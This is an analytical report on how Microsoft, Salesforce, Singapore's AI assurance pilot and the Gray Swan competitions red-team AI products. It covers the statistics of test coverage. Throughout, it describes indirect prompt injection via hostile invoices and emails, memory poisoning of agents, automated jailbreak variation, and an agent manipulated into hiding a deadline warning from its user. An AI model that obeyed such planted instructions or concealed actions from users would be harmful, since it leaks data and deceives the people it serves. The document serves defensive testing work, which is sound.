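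People still choose the objective and decide whether a result matters. Microsoft's team found that an LLM judge may detect hate speech or sexual content well enough but is less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. For the email assistant, PyRIT could generate a thousand versions of a hostile invoice, but only after someone had realised that the customers' accounts departments receive invoices from strangers.

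Researchers at Microsoft also found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and LLM judges, both of which the company uses. They said these gaps can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. This finding supports IMDA's advice that people check a sample of an LLM judge's verdicts.

Some of the necessary knowledge may be outside the company. In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. It has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and it is building a network of specialists who can join tests that need particular languages or expertise. Microsoft now describes outside expertise as essential in many cases, but it has not published findings from the alliance that show what its own staff had missed.

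Microsoft's process starts with red-teaming, followed by measurement. In the measurement system it described in 2025, one model simulates an adversarial user talking to the product, and another labels the product's answers according to policies that experts wrote. People check the second model's labels against their own. If a red-teamer found that the email assistant obeyed instructions in invoices, a system like this could estimate how often it did so across thousands of invented invoices.

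### Turning findings into permanent tests

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presented RAMPART, a tool for keeping red-teaming findings as tests, because findings are easy to lose once engineers have fixed them. RAMPART builds on PyRIT, which is mainly for security researchers attacking a finished system, but Microsoft designed RAMPART for the engineers building an agent. An engineer writes a test that describes a scenario, connects it to the agent, and checks which tools the agent used and what changed as a result. The test can then run automatically whenever the code changes.

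For the email assistant, the red team's hostile invoice would become one of these tests. The test would fail if the assistant forwarded any mail, whatever it wrote in its summary. RAMPART is most developed for testing indirect prompt injection, so it suits this kind of product particularly well.

RAMPART can run a test several times and pass it if enough of the runs are safe. Microsoft gives the example of requiring an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. That would be far too lenient for forwarding private mail. An assistant that did so in one run out of ten would still pass a test of ten independent runs about 93% of the time. A stricter vendor could allow no failures, but it would need about 300 safe runs in a row to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%.

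The main public evidence of RAMPART's value concerns speed. In CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft's new red team combo AI agents*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, said the tool had helped reduce a week of manual work on a reported vulnerability to hours. That work included reproducing the flaw, finding variants, patching them and testing again. Saving that much time would help a vendor with a launch date, but this is one executive's description of his own company's tool, and it does not show that products now ship with fewer flaws.

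Clarity, the other tool, is meant for use before anyone writes code. The team describes the problem it is trying to solve, and several AI reviewers then look for possible failures from different angles, such as security and human error. The tool stores the answers alongside the code and prompts the team to revisit them when the plan changes. Microsoft built it because, in its experience, the most expensive safety failures almost always result from design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough. The company gives no tally, but the claim carries some weight because it runs against red-teamers' obvious interest in emphasising flaws that only red-teaming can find.

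### Microsoft's own email-sending agent

Copilot Cowork is much like the email assistant, since it can send mail and manage calendars. Before release, reviewers and the AI Red Team identified its main risks as jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy. The product team then built custom evaluations for these risks.

Microsoft says the results "showed a higher degree of resistance across these risk areas while maintaining ...". It does not say what the resistance was higher than, how many attacks the team tried or how many succeeded, so a customer would learn almost nothing about whether Cowork was safe enough for a finance department.

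The account of the safeguards is more useful. Cowork asks the user to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the user already allowed it in the original instructions. It works within the user's existing permissions, treats outside material with caution and flags suspected prompt injections.

Limiting the agent to the user's permissions prevents it from opening a colleague's private files, but it could still send the user's own files to a stranger, which is the more obvious danger from a hostile email. The approval step addresses that danger, but it has an exception. The agent might reasonably treat an instruction such as "reply to everyone who is waiting for an answer" as permission to send, and the user may never see the messages first. A tester could check how broadly the product interprets such instructions. Outside researchers have reported flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot,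 the wider product that contains Cowork, so Microsoft's own testing evidently does not catch everything.

### Salesforce's tests of a coding assistant

Salesforce has published less about individual attacks and more about organising the people who carry them out. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products* (Cha, Lugo and Tan, September 2024) describes tests of Agentforce for Developers, formerly Einstein for Developers, a tool that writes code for customising Salesforce's software.

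Salesforce began the work with a bug bounty in which employees reported suspected weaknesses. It scored the reports on a rubric that prioritized bias, safety and privacy. The highest scorer, a product vulnerability engineer, won a cash prize.

Some employees examined what would happen if a customer asked the tool for code to predict purchases, and found that the code might give weight to attributes such as gender. This failure is more awkward than an offensive sentence in a chat window because people reading the tool's reply might not notice it, and the customer might use the code for years.

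Salesforce's responsible AI team then looked for areas the employees had not covered well. It wrote adversarial prompts by hand under six broad headings, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. It later worked with the product and research teams to narrow these headings to criteria that suited the product, such as toxic output, leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups. It wrote new prompts for these criteria, then refined the system and its guardrails.

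Cha and colleagues report that the new guardrails reduced problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90%. They do not say how many prompts the team used or how many problematic outputs there were originally. A fall from 200 to 20 would be much stronger evidence than a fall from ten to one, which could more easily be luck. The share of adversarial prompts that still work is also unknown. If half worked originally, one in twenty would still work.

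It would also help to know whether the team measured the improvement on fresh prompts, and how many harmless requests the new guardrails refused. The 90% figure is reasonable evidence that the guardrails changed the tool's behaviour on the prompts the team tried, but a customer can't infer from it how safe the tool was at launch.

### The outside vendor

Salesforce also hired an outside firm to attack Agentforce for Developers. The firm used adversarial prompts to try to make the tool produce biased or toxic output. Salesforce says outside experts also carried out some unstructured attacks. Tan, Salesforce's responsible AI director, said internal and external testers each reveal blind spots the other might miss.

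This is a sensible reason to hire outsiders, but the published account gives no example of a blind spot the firm found. The firm's results are not public, and the 90% figure comes from the passage about internal testing. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the outside test found anything new or was worth the fee.

Salesforce did publish advice for other buyers of red-teaming services. It recommends choosing a firm with a good record of adversarial testing in the buyer's own field. The testers should understand the product and its terminology, and be able to write software that generates useful prompts at scale. For the email assistant, this might mean someone who knows how a law firm handles confidential correspondence and can use that knowledge to produce several hundred realistic messages.

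The buyer should also give the testers examples of good and bad adversarial prompts, and sample their prompts and the product's outputs during the work. If the firm was only running stock jailbreaks, these checks would reveal it before the budget was spent. The last piece of advice is to limit the test to a particular product or a few risks, because testers produce more and better results that way than when they try to break everything.

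Some of this advice conflicts with the reason for hiring an outsider. If a vendor supplies the examples, chooses the risks and corrects the prompts, the testers may end up checking for problems the vendor has already checked for. To guard against this, the email vendor could limit how much of the product is tested but leave the testers some time for attacks they choose themselves.

### Salesforce's automated tool and its hackathon

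Salesforce built its own automated tool, *fuzzai*, around the time Microsoft released PyRIT. The name comes from fuzzing, an older security method in which software feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs to find bugs. Fuzzai varies attacks that have already worked, either in Salesforce's own manual tests or in public, to look for similar ones.

Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary*, from about November 2024, describes "mutators", which use a model to reword a prompt while keeping its meaning, and "judges", which classify the replies. The model may refuse to reword an attack, or may carry out the request instead. Salesforce therefore uses further judges to check that each new prompt is usable. Without that check, a test could appear to include thousands of attacks when many of them were refusals.

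The tool contributed to nearly 60 findings across eight Salesforce technologies, including Agentforce for Developers. Product teams reviewed all of them, but Salesforce does not give their severity or say how many led to a change. The company also used fuzzai to improve a prompt injection detector. It reports that recall, the share of real attacks the detector catches, improved by 27%, while the false alarm rate fell to a third of the previous model's. These results are more informative than the 90% figure because they cover both missed attacks and blocked harmless inputs, though Salesforce again gives no starting values.

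Automation also depends on how engineers built the product. If testers can reach a feature only through its ordinary screens, they may have to enter prompts by hand, which is impractical when there are hundreds. Salesforce recommends designing products so that software can operate them during a test. It also keeps its test data in a form that lets other teams repeat a test without altering the original. The company concedes that it sometimes has to improvise data and that its test plans are not always very detailed.

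Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes the company's first red-teaming hackathon, which ran for several weeks with prizes and a live leaderboard. The company recruited more than 100 employees to attack a chat model from its xGen family, which also supports Agentforce for Developers. Participants could write in any language, change the model's default instructions and remain anonymous. Most of the unusual attacks came from people who chose anonymity, perhaps because employees are more inventive when colleagues cannot see their names.

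The hackathon produced thousands of prompts and responses, and Salesforce calculated success rates for different kinds of harm but did not publish them. Participants reported their own successes, and the leaderboard gave them an incentive to overstate them, so the claims needed checking. Salesforce used both people and software to review the data for harmful answers, needless refusals, and replies in which the model first declined a request and then fulfilled it. A crude judge might count this last kind as safe because it begins with a refusal.

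This test covered a model rather than a finished product, and customers may not be able to change the default instructions as the participants did. Salesforce has since recognised that agents need a different kind of test, because a privacy problem may appear only when an agent calls a function to retrieve customer records. The company was therefore exploring artificial environments in which agents could use tools and interact with one another.

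### Gaps in the companies' evidence

Company accounts are good evidence of how failures happen. For example, one outdated video component is enough to prove that an AI product can have a conventional security flaw. These accounts are much weaker evidence of how often failures happen or how many of them testing prevents, because each company decides which cases to describe and which numbers to release.

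When the companies do give numbers, they often leave out a figure needed to interpret them. Microsoft had people review more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2, the successor to its first image generator, and reports that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. Salesforce paid outside hackers over $6.2 million in 2025, and 696 of them submitted more than 4,000 reports to its bug bounty, but the company does not say how many of those reports concerned AI. Customers can also read Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) for Agentforce, which confirms that a test took place and describes its scope but contains no findings.

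Vendors have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and a vendor may owe its customers confidentiality. Those reasons apply much less to summary figures, such as the number of attacks tried and the share that worked before and after a fix.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found that it was often unclear what companies meant by red-teaming. They accept that firms may be doing effective work in private, but they think that treating red-teaming, as companies publicly define it, as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". The more specific accounts from Microsoft and Salesforce partly answer this criticism because they show what the testers did and why a particular repair might work. The sentence about Cowork's "higher degree of resistance"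 doesn't answer it, because it lacks those details.

Neither company reports what happened to comparable products that were not red-teamed. A rough substitute for that comparison would be to count, for each product, the serious flaws that testers found before launch and those that outsiders reported later. Microsoft says its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. It has not published how many of those cases involved products that its red team had already tested.

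## Singapore's trials pairing software makers with outside testers

IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 firms that specialise in testing such applications. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Taiwan, Germany and the United States. The pilot led to a case study in the same format for each of the 17 applications, so it gives a more even picture than the accounts from Microsoft and Salesforce, because those companies chose which of their tests to describe.

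AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules. Each application had to use an LLM or a multimodal model, which also handles material such as images or sound. The application had to be live or intended for launch. The tests had to be technical, so an audit of the company's procedures did not qualify, and they had to cover the application as well as the model inside it. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, so all 17 tests were third-party assessments.

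The organisers did not ask to see the results, which probably made it easier for companies to take part, since IMDA is a regulator. The case studies therefore describe how testers worked but include very little about what they found, so nobody can use the pilot to estimate how many flaws an outside tester catches.

Most of the applications in the pilot also already had users. Nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. The pilot therefore provides less evidence about whether findings can delay a release. Testers often worked in a staging copy, as they would before a launch, so their methods still apply well enough to pre-launch testing.

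Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for the public. A person checked or acted on the output in 12 cases. Most applications summarised documents or used them to answer questions, and three used an LLM to direct an agent's work.

### How participants chose risks and methods

Each deployer listed the risks that worried it most, and the pairs then tested as many as they had time for. Inaccuracy was the most common risk, in 15 cases, followed by harmful content and breaches of industry rules, with nine each. Only three cases tested security. These priorities make sense for tools that summarise documents for trained staff, but they mean the pilot produced much less evidence about hidden instructions and stolen data than about wrong answers.

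AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the report on the pilot, describes two ways of narrowing the list of risks. Some pairs rated each risk in a published AI risk framework for their application, which is reassuring when a regulator might ask questions later. Others started with what the deployer feared most, which was faster, but a company may have to justify its choices afterwards. Changi Airport and Fourtitude, which both had public chatbots, took this second approach.

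Testers used simulation in ten cases, inventing unusual but innocent situations to see how the application responded. In nine they used test data made for that application, such as questions with known answers from its own documents. They red-teamed seven applications and ran benchmarks on five. These counts overlap because many pairs combined methods. Benchmarks were useful for general problems such as toxic language, but no public benchmark could show whether a chatbot had correctly reported one company's internal policies.

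Internal tools were red-teamed as well as public products. Vulcan, a testing firm, tried to get a manufacturer's internal knowledge bot to disclose confidential intellectual property and its own hidden instructions, which a disgruntled employee could also try to do.

Most pairs used both LLM judges and human reviewers to score the answers. The report's text lists 14 cases that used LLM judges, 13 that used human reviewers and ten that used fixed rules, while its table lists 13, 14 and nine.

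Choosing a measure took thought, because a "faithfulness" score can mean either the share of statements that the source supports or the share that it does not contradict. If the email assistant added a deadline to its summary of a message that mentions none, the summary would fail the first test but pass the second. An average score can also hide an error that makes a summary useless. The foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy report, where a summary with the wrong number of polyps may be worthless even if everything else in it is correct.

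Changi General Hospital's application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up care according to published guidelines. Its tester, SoftServe, added two checks on the intermediate steps, neither of which needed an LLM judge. SoftServe compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, then ran the extracted facts through the guidelines' decision tree to see what the recommendation should have been. If the facts were right but the recommendation was wrong, engineers would know that the application had misapplied the guidelines.

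### Five products sold to other businesses

Fourtitude, MIND Interview, Tookitaki, Unique and ultra mAInds had built applications for business clients to use, so their cases are the closest to a SaaS vendor's.

Tookitaki sells software that helps financial institutions investigate possible money laundering. Its assistant, FinMate, summarises each alert and answers investigators' questions about it. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), the testing firm Resaro had no real client data, so it invented alerts and checked whether FinMate reported their facts correctly. It used 200 alerts in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 that it had deliberately corrupted, for example by misspelling a customer's name or entering a negative age.

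Resaro also put 300 questions to FinMate's chatbot. Some were written as if by an investigator who was breaking the rules, perhaps by asking for another customer's personal information or for tips on getting an alert closed automatically. Resaro wrote a set of forbidden requests by hand, generated variations and checked whether the chatbot refused them. This approach suits a product used by trusted employees, because their access makes misuse dangerous.

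Unique's assistant helps bank staff research investments and draft recommendations. QuantPi, its tester, started with about 100 anonymised samples from Unique and altered them to make 100 more, for instance by adding typos. QuantPi scored the answers and separately tested whether the search component had fetched the right documents.

Unique reports in *AI Verify Foundation*, its own account of the pilot, that the results showed where poor retrieval led to poor answers, and that it adjusted its search and prompts accordingly. This is one of the few public statements that a vendor in the pilot changed its product because of the tests. Unique gives no scores from before or after, so readers cannot tell how much the changes helped.

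AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025) reports that the sample was too small for strong statistical conclusions, and that the two companies could not tell whether a score of 0.4 was good without a similar product to compare it with. They had identified misuse by advisers and disclosure of too much client data as risks, but the pilot concentrated on accuracy, and they left jailbreak testing for later.

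MIND Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells a tool that scores job candidates' answers to three interview questions. Fairly AI tested it for bias by keeping the answers fixed and changing the candidate's sex and race. It then calculated an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that gets high scores divided by the share for the most successful group. If 50% of the men and 35% of the women got high scores, the women's ratio would be 70%, below the 80% that Fairly AI required.

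According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), the pair left security out because the scoring tool is for internal use and outsiders have no direct access to it. That reasoning is weak because candidates write the answers that the model reads, and they have an obvious motive to influence the score. A candidate who never logs in could still carry out an indirect prompt injection by putting instructions to the model in an answer. An internal email assistant has the same weakness if anyone can send it email.

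UltraScale, made by ultra mAInds, connects to more than 550 SaaS interfaces, databases and internal systems so that employees can search them in one place. AIQURIS profiled the product's risks to decide which mattered, and another firm did the testing. AIQURIS rated several legal, security, ethical and performance risks as high or critical. It was concerned about confidential data, incomplete audit trails and weaknesses that might let someone manipulate the system undetected.

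AIDX then tested the quality of UltraScale's translations and whether the product would produce harmful content. AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) reports that AIDX used 997 benchmark sentences for translation and about 160 prompts per language for harmful content, and that the harmful-content tests involved no red-teaming or prompt injection. Translation was worth testing because it is a selling point of the product, but a client deciding whether to connect its internal systems to UltraScale would learn nothing from these tests about the security risks that AIQURIS had rated high.

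Fourtitude's chatbot, Assure.ai, answers questions from the public on behalf of companies and government agencies. Fourtitude worried that a model developed abroad might offend racial or religious sensitivities in Malaysia or break local law. It gave the testing firm, AIDX, 68 starting prompts that drew on local knowledge AIDX lacked. AIDX applied ten attack methods to each prompt, producing 680 adversarial cases.

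AIDX also ran the same test cases on the underlying model without Fourtitude's safeguards. This is a good design because the difference between the two scores measures what the safeguards contribute. However, AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) illustrates the improvement only in disguised form, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was.

People reviewed only the high-risk answers that the automatic scorer had rated badly, so they could correct false alarms but would not normally see an offensive answer that the scorer had passed. The partners also had trouble defining a successful defence, since a chatbot that refuses every question about religion would avoid offence but be useless to someone asking about office hours during Ramadan.

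### Two testers for one airport chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions on topics such as transit and shopping. Two firms tested it in very different ways.

PRISM Eval attacked it with software that sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activity and misinformation, and refined the prompts along the way. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information) and counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack.

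Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers in about 100 conversations for each topic in the airport's knowledge base and looked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. To find invented facts, its judge split every reply into claims and looked for each one in the airport's documents. Guardrails AI adjusted its judges three or four times until their decisions matched what the airport wanted, and people then checked a sample from every topic.

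Each approach could miss what the other was designed to find. PRISM Eval did not check facts, so a chatbot that sent travellers to the wrong terminal could have done well in its test. Guardrails AI's simulated travellers did not try to extract harmful instructions. Both firms looked for hateful or toxic language, but neither set of results is public, so readers cannot check whether the two testers agreed about the same product.

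The airport had no accepted standard for deciding whether AskMax was robust enough. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it needed to get an undesirable answer and compared AskMax with models on its own leaderboard. The comparison had limited value because, as AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) acknowledges, a chatbot with filters and its own documents differs greatly from a bare model. The airport interpreted the results against its own expectations of quality.

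PRISM Eval's tool was also designed largely to test models. Its future tests of complete chatbots would benefit from techniques specific to each product, including a wider range of prompt injections. AskMax's 27,000 adversarial prompts, by far the larger set, could therefore still leave out an important kind of attack.

### Attacks on a fact-checking agent

People send suspicious messages over WhatsApp to CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in the pilot. Its agent searches the web and checks links before judging whether a message is a scam. CheckMate had more reason than most to worry about attackers, because scammers would gain if the agent declared their messages genuine.

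The testing firm Advai began with 450 ready-made prompts, mostly from public datasets of prompt injections. Its experts then wrote 386 prompts for CheckMate and used an LLM to produce 380 more in the same style, which they ran repeatedly for a total of 1,112 queries. They looked for harmful output, inputs that stopped the service from responding, and dangerous messages that it accepted as true.

CheckMate resisted a variety of attacks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025). Advai attributes this largely to the service's design. CheckMate handles each submission as a single exchange, allows a narrow range of outputs, and reviews inputs and outputs separately. This explanation is Advai's judgement, not a measured effect, because nobody tested the same model in a different design. It is still encouraging for vendors that rent their models, because they control the design.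 The email assistant would give an attacker fewer options if it returned only a short summary than if it held an open-ended conversation.

Advai also found that ready-made benchmarks were a poor guide to CheckMate's robustness because they could not account for its particular instructions and review steps. Knowing how the agent passed work from one step to the next helped the testers refine their attacks, which supports OWASP's advice to give testers some inside knowledge.

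### The time it took and what got in the way

Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds. Most used a few hundred test cases. The cases with detailed figures, including two from a later programme called the Sandbox, give an idea of the range:

| Application | Material tested | Deployer's time | Tester's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique's investment assistant | 200 samples | 16 hours | 60 hours |
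| Tookitaki's FinMate | 400 summaries and 300 questions | About 30 hours | About 120 hours |
| AskMax, with PRISM Eval | About 27,000 prompts | About 50 hours, plus a week of developers' time | About 50 hours |
| CheckMate | 836 prompts, plus 1,112 generated queries | Not published | 137 hours |
| SAVOS (Sandbox) | Not published | About 100 hours | About 120 hours |
| Earlybird's accounting agents (Sandbox) | About 100 documents | 3 days | 25 days |

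The number of prompts is a poor guide to the work involved. PRISM Eval sent 27,000 prompts in about 50 hours because its software wrote and scored them. Advai used far fewer prompts but spent 115 hours on human evaluation alone. Preparation and reporting also take time. Fourtitude's schedule of 11 working days included three for discussion and connecting the systems, one for the first round of tests, and three for preparing and reviewing the report.

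Computing costs were small where participants disclosed them. Unique's model cost $3.60 to run. But some costs were artificially low, because AIDX waived its experts' fees for the ultra mAInds test and Hewlett Packard Enterprise gave Tookitaki's project free use of a model. For a vendor planning its own assessment, the hours are a better guide than the prices.

Finding suitable test data was the most common obstacle, affecting 13 of the 17 cases. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, confidentiality, privacy and security rules hindered testing in five cases, and problems with access to the application or its speed also affected five. UltraScale, for example, could process only about 1,000 translations an hour. In four cases testers lacked detailed traces, and in another four they struggled to get enough time from specialists such as doctors or bankers.

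Three pairs had trouble getting consistent results. At MIND Interview, the same answer could receive different scores on different runs, so Fairly AI had to work out how many runs it needed to attribute a difference to the candidate's race or sex. A vendor could avoid some of these problems by building a test connection and keeping good logs before it hires testers. The email vendor could also start collecting permission to use anonymised messages, or writing realistic invented ones, well before the testers arrive.

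### What a few hundred tests can establish

The calculation behind the 300 safe runs suggested for a RAMPART test also applies to the pilot's few hundred cases. If each case is an independent, random example of how customers use the product, and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so about 1% is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives the approximate limit.

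| Tests with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 3,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | About 1,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 30 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot distinguish a product that never fails from one that fails once in 500 uses. A 1% limit is far too high for leaks between customers, so the email vendor would need to rely on permission checks that do not depend on the model.

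If three of the 300 cases fail, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

Related test cases provide less information than independent ones. AIDX's 680 attacks on Assure.ai came from 68 starting prompts. If all ten versions of a prompt tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be little more informative than one with 68 independent cases. If no attacks succeeded, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.4% with 680 independent cases, but about 4.3% with 68. The same caution applies to Unique's 200 samples, half of which were altered versions of the other half.

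A guest article in the pilot report by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Guardrails AI, also gives IMDA's figure of 10,000 prompts for catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The figure should be about 92,000. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 30,000 prompts.

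These calculations assume that failures turn up at random, so they don't apply to an attacker, who looks for them. An assistant might mishandle only one in a million messages from ordinary correspondents yet obey a particular hidden instruction every time, and the failure rate on ordinary mail is irrelevant once an attacker has found that instruction.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 3,000 attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one works, and software can easily make that many. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures. They may also use a method the tester never thought of, in which case more test prompts of the old kind would not help.

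A clean red-teaming result is therefore better expressed in terms of effort, as the time that testers with certain skills and access spent on a product without getting in. Mohiuddin suggests measuring how long it takes to bypass the defences, and PRISM Eval's average number of steps is a similar measure. The email vendor could use either one to check whether its latest changes had made the assistant harder to break, though neither gives the probability that a customer will suffer an attack.

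### The Sandbox and the first agent cases

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). IMDA wanted it to fill some of the pilot's gaps. *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025) reported that the sandbox would extend testing to agents, data leakage and prompt injection.

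Applicants must offer something new, such as a type of application or risk that earlier cases did not cover. The programme introduces them to testers and may pay part of the fee. Participants must publish their methods, their thresholds, the difficulties they met and the effort involved, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). They can keep the results confidential, and taking part does not certify an application.

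AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. It also announces an accreditation programme for testers. The 30 appear to include applications tested in the earlier pilot, since AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 cases for 2025 and 13 for 2026, so the Sandbox itself probably added fewer than 30.

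Fourtitude, Changi General Hospital and the technology company NCS all came back, each with a different tester from the first time. This suggests they found the exercise worthwhile, although publicity and possible funding may also have attracted them.

Two of the newer cases involve agents that businesses could buy. SAVOS, from the recruitment software company impress.ai, includes a feature that interviews job candidates by chat and decides what to ask next, without human supervision. Asenion, formerly Fairly AI, tested it. The company had left security out of its test of MIND Interview, but this time it attacked SAVOS with adversarial prompts, including attacks spread over several messages.

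Asenion stopped testing a category of risk as soon as one attack succeeded, and treated that category as high risk. If no attack succeeded, it kept testing until it was 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 1%. If the tests are independent, that takes 299 in a row without a successful attack. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* does not report how many tests Asenion ran or which categories failed.

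Stopping early saves money when a single failure is enough to block a launch. It is less useful to the engineers, who learn about only one weakness at a time, so the tester has to start again after each repair. The 1% limit also applies only to the kinds of prompts that Asenion used, and a candidate determined to cheat might try something else. Even with those prompts, a system can pass by luck. If the true failure rate in each of four categories were just above 1%, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one would pass.

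Much of the difficulty came from how impress.ai had built SAVOS. It had no test interface, and testers could reach its main feature only by logging in as a user. The agent's replies also depended on everything said earlier in the conversation, which made it hard to restart a test from the same point. Both companies had to write extra software, and the project took four months of weekly meetings. impress.ai concluded that developers should design AI features for testing from the start, and its product plans now describe the risks of new features and how to reduce them.

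Earlybird's accounting agents are even closer to the email assistant. One reads incoming emails, extracts details from receipts and invoices, and writes entries directly into a company's ledger. Others classify transactions and match them with bank records. The agents also store past decisions and can reuse them for familiar transactions without repeating the analysis. This saves time, but one bad decision could affect many later entries.

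Knovel Engineering tested the agents with about 100 invoices, receipts and bank statements. It blurred and rotated some of them to imitate careless phone photographs, and manipulated others to see whether malicious content could affect the accounts. It also tested whether a manipulated document could influence later decisions through the agents' memory, which examining each document separately could not reveal.

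AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* reports that the agents worked reliably on normal and poor-quality documents, and that the effects of isolated hostile documents did not spread to later work. Knovel found the agents' memory comparatively hard to manipulate because financial records have a fixed structure with little room for free text. An email assistant would not have that protection because its ordinary input is free text from strangers.

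The case study gives neither success rates nor the number of hostile documents among the 100. Its account of the memory tests is especially vague. It reports that they "highlighted the importance of layered validation controls" and human oversight, which could mean that the existing controls worked or that Knovel found a way around them. A business considering letting these agents write to its ledger would need to ask Earlybird which happened.

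## Experiments and competitions that measure attacks and testers

Public red-teaming competitions give both the number of attacks that testers tried and the share that worked, which company accounts and Singapore's case studies rarely do. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two that targeted agents and led to detailed papers.

### Two competitions with prizes

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition held in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The organisers built 44 simulated products, each an AI agent with its own tools and rules. One was a medical clerk that could look up 100 patients but had to keep each patient's records from the others. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules, either by chatting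 with them or by hiding instructions in material the agents read. An LLM judge scored the results, and participants could appeal to human experts.

Almost 2,000 people took part in a competition with $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and produced more than 62,000 violations, a success rate of about 3.4%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates that Gray Swan puts between 1.47% and 6.49%.

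Hidden instructions had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The overall average in that breakdown is 12.7%, so it must count attempts differently from the 3.4% figure, perhaps by session. The gap is still a concern for the email vendor, whose assistant reads text from strangers all day.

Gray Swan held the second competition in late 2025 and limited it to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a malicious marketing message gets the agent to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave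 it out of the summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that at least one attack succeeded against every model, but also that success rates differed sharply between models.

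Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the concealment test. An email vendor would need to count every harmful action as a successful attack, concealed or not, because if an assistant sends private mail to a stranger, telling the user afterwards doesn't undo the leak.

Newer models have since replaced most of those in both competitions, so the patterns in the results matter more than the scores. Gray Swan still runs these competitions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the second one up to August 2026. In October, Kahn reported a new version for agents with $300,000 in prizes (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

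### Why a low success rate still means that every model fails

The attack success rate is an average over all attempts, whereas "every model fell" requires only one success against each model. If attempts are independent, an attacker facing Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate would need 139 attempts for an even chance of success and about 600 for a 95% chance. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, 34 attempts would give a 95% chance. People made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, so about 60 succeeded even at its low rate.

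Some goals are much harder to achieve than others. In the main competition, attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios but beat Opus in only 13. The lack of a successful attack in the other 24 doesn't show that Opus is safe in them. If attackers had spread their attempts on Opus evenly, each scenario would have received about 324, and no successes in 324 independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.9%.

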